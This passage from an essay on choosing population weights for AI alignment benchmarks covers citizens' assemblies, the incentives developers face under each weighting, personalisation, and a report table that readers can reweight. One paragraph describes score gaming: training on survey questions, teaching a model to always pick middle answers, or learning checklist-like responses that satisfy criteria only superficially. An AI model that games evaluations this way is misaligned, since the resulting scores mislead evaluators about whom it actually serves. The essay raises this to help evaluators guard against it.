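A practical reply is that every institution starts with rules somebody imposed, and what matters is whether people can challenge and revise them. Choosing someone without a stake in the result also helps. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to address the pace of AI development. A similar body could choose weights for a benchmark. If organisers drew 1,000 members at random from the five populations, E would have two seats on average and a 14 percent chance of having none. Reserving seats for E would prevent this, but it would already depart from population weighting.

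### What happens when developers optimise the score

Once a score affects sales or reputation, developers have a reason to raise it as cheaply as possible. For a mean, they should work wherever this ratio is highest:

priority = weight × attainable gain in the population's score / cost

The choice of τ changes which languages come first, but costs matter as much as weights. Suppose that raising model X's score by 0.01 costs 1 unit in A and B, 3 in C, 5 in D and 10 in E, because the small populations have less text and fewer testers. The table shows how much each population's gain adds to the global score per unit of cost, relative to A.

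| Population | Cost of a 0.01 gain | Mean, population weighting | Mean, equal group weighting | Power mean with p = −2, equal group weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.42 |
| C | 3 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| D | 5 | 0.006 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| E | 10 | 0.0003 | 0.10 | 2.70 |

Under equal group weighting, A and B still come first, although X already serves them best. Equal weights direct effort to badly served populations only if improvements there aren't much more expensive than elsewhere. With p = −2, E comes first because its low score outweighs its high cost. A subsidy for data collection in E could also put it first without changing the score.

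Optimisation can also raise a score without serving anyone better. A developer could train on the survey questions or, if the evaluator takes the minimum of Wasserstein scores, teach the model to always pick the middle answer. Hitzig and colleagues regard their score mainly as a diagnostic, and warn that models could learn verbose, checklist-like responses that satisfy criteria only superficially. The Collective Intelligence Project, by contrast, plans public leaderboards for qualities such as truthfulness that labs can "directly optimize for" during training.

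Some pressure to optimise for a global score is welcome, because it could give researchers a reason to cover more languages. Blasi and colleagues found that papers covering more languages don't attract more citations, so researchers have little academic incentive to do this work. Evaluators can reduce the risk of gaming by publishing the populations, weights and formula but keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. They should also interview new people, because a model can otherwise be fitted to the quirks of one sample of a thousand people.

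### Whether adapting to each user solves the problem

If a system could give every user answers that suit them, all five populations could in principle score 1, and the choice of weights would not affect the overall score. Current systems are far from this. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, asking GPT-5.4 to predict the answers of people from a particular country closed only about a fifth of the distance to their real answers.

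Developers have limited budgets even when they aim for perfect adaptation. At the costs above, 10 units could raise A's score by 0.10 or E's by 0.01. Under population weighting, the first option raises the global score by 0.06 and the second by 0.00002. With adaptation, the conflict is therefore over whose data the developer collects and whose complaints it investigates, rather than over the model's answers.

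A system that adapts to a user's country can also fail minorities, because it will give them the majority's answers unless it has better information. Zarinah Agnew, research director at the Collective Intelligence Project, describes tests that compare models' predictions for demographic groups with those groups' answers in the project's dialogues. Such tests can show which communities a model misrepresents, if enough of their members took part.

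Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A developer must set limits on what users can change, for instance whether a model may endorse wife-beating to users who approve of it. The developer also has to choose how the model responds when it has no information about the user. OpenAI says it invests in personalisation but still wants public input because "the defaults of a model are powerful". When a model drafts a law or summarises a dispute, the same text has to serve many people. Evaluators could score adapted answers and defaults separately, since the weights matter differently for each.

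### A report that readers can reweight

When a single number can't settle the comparison, an evaluator can publish one table with enough detail for readers to apply their own weights. The table below uses the three models from the running example and invented survey details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the score measures | Match between default answers and survey answers, from 0 to 1, averaged over individuals |
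| Populations | A, B, C, D and E, from a list fixed before testing; no known population omitted |
| Scores for X, Y and Z | A: 0.90, 0.70, 0.60; B: 0.80, 0.70, 0.60; C: 0.60, 0.80, 0.60; D: 0.50, 0.80, 0.60; E: 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 |
| Sample | 1,000 people per population; margin of error about 0.01 for each score |
| Weights | Population weighting: 60, 30, 8, 1.8 and 0.2 percent |
| Combining rule | Mean |
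| Global scores | X 0.838, Y 0.709, Z 0.600 |
| Worst-served population | E for X (0.30) and Y (0.40); Z scores 0.60 everywhere |
| Ranking range for the mean | X first if τ is above 0.23, Y first if it is lower; Z last for every τ from 0 to 1 |
| Result under another rule | Z first under the minimum |
| Who chose | The evaluator's staff chose the populations, weights and rule before testing; nobody from E took part |

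Readers should know that the members of E, the population that X and Y serve worst, had no say in a weighting that gives them 0.2 percent. The last entry records this, but it is easy to leave out because it doesn't affect the numbers.
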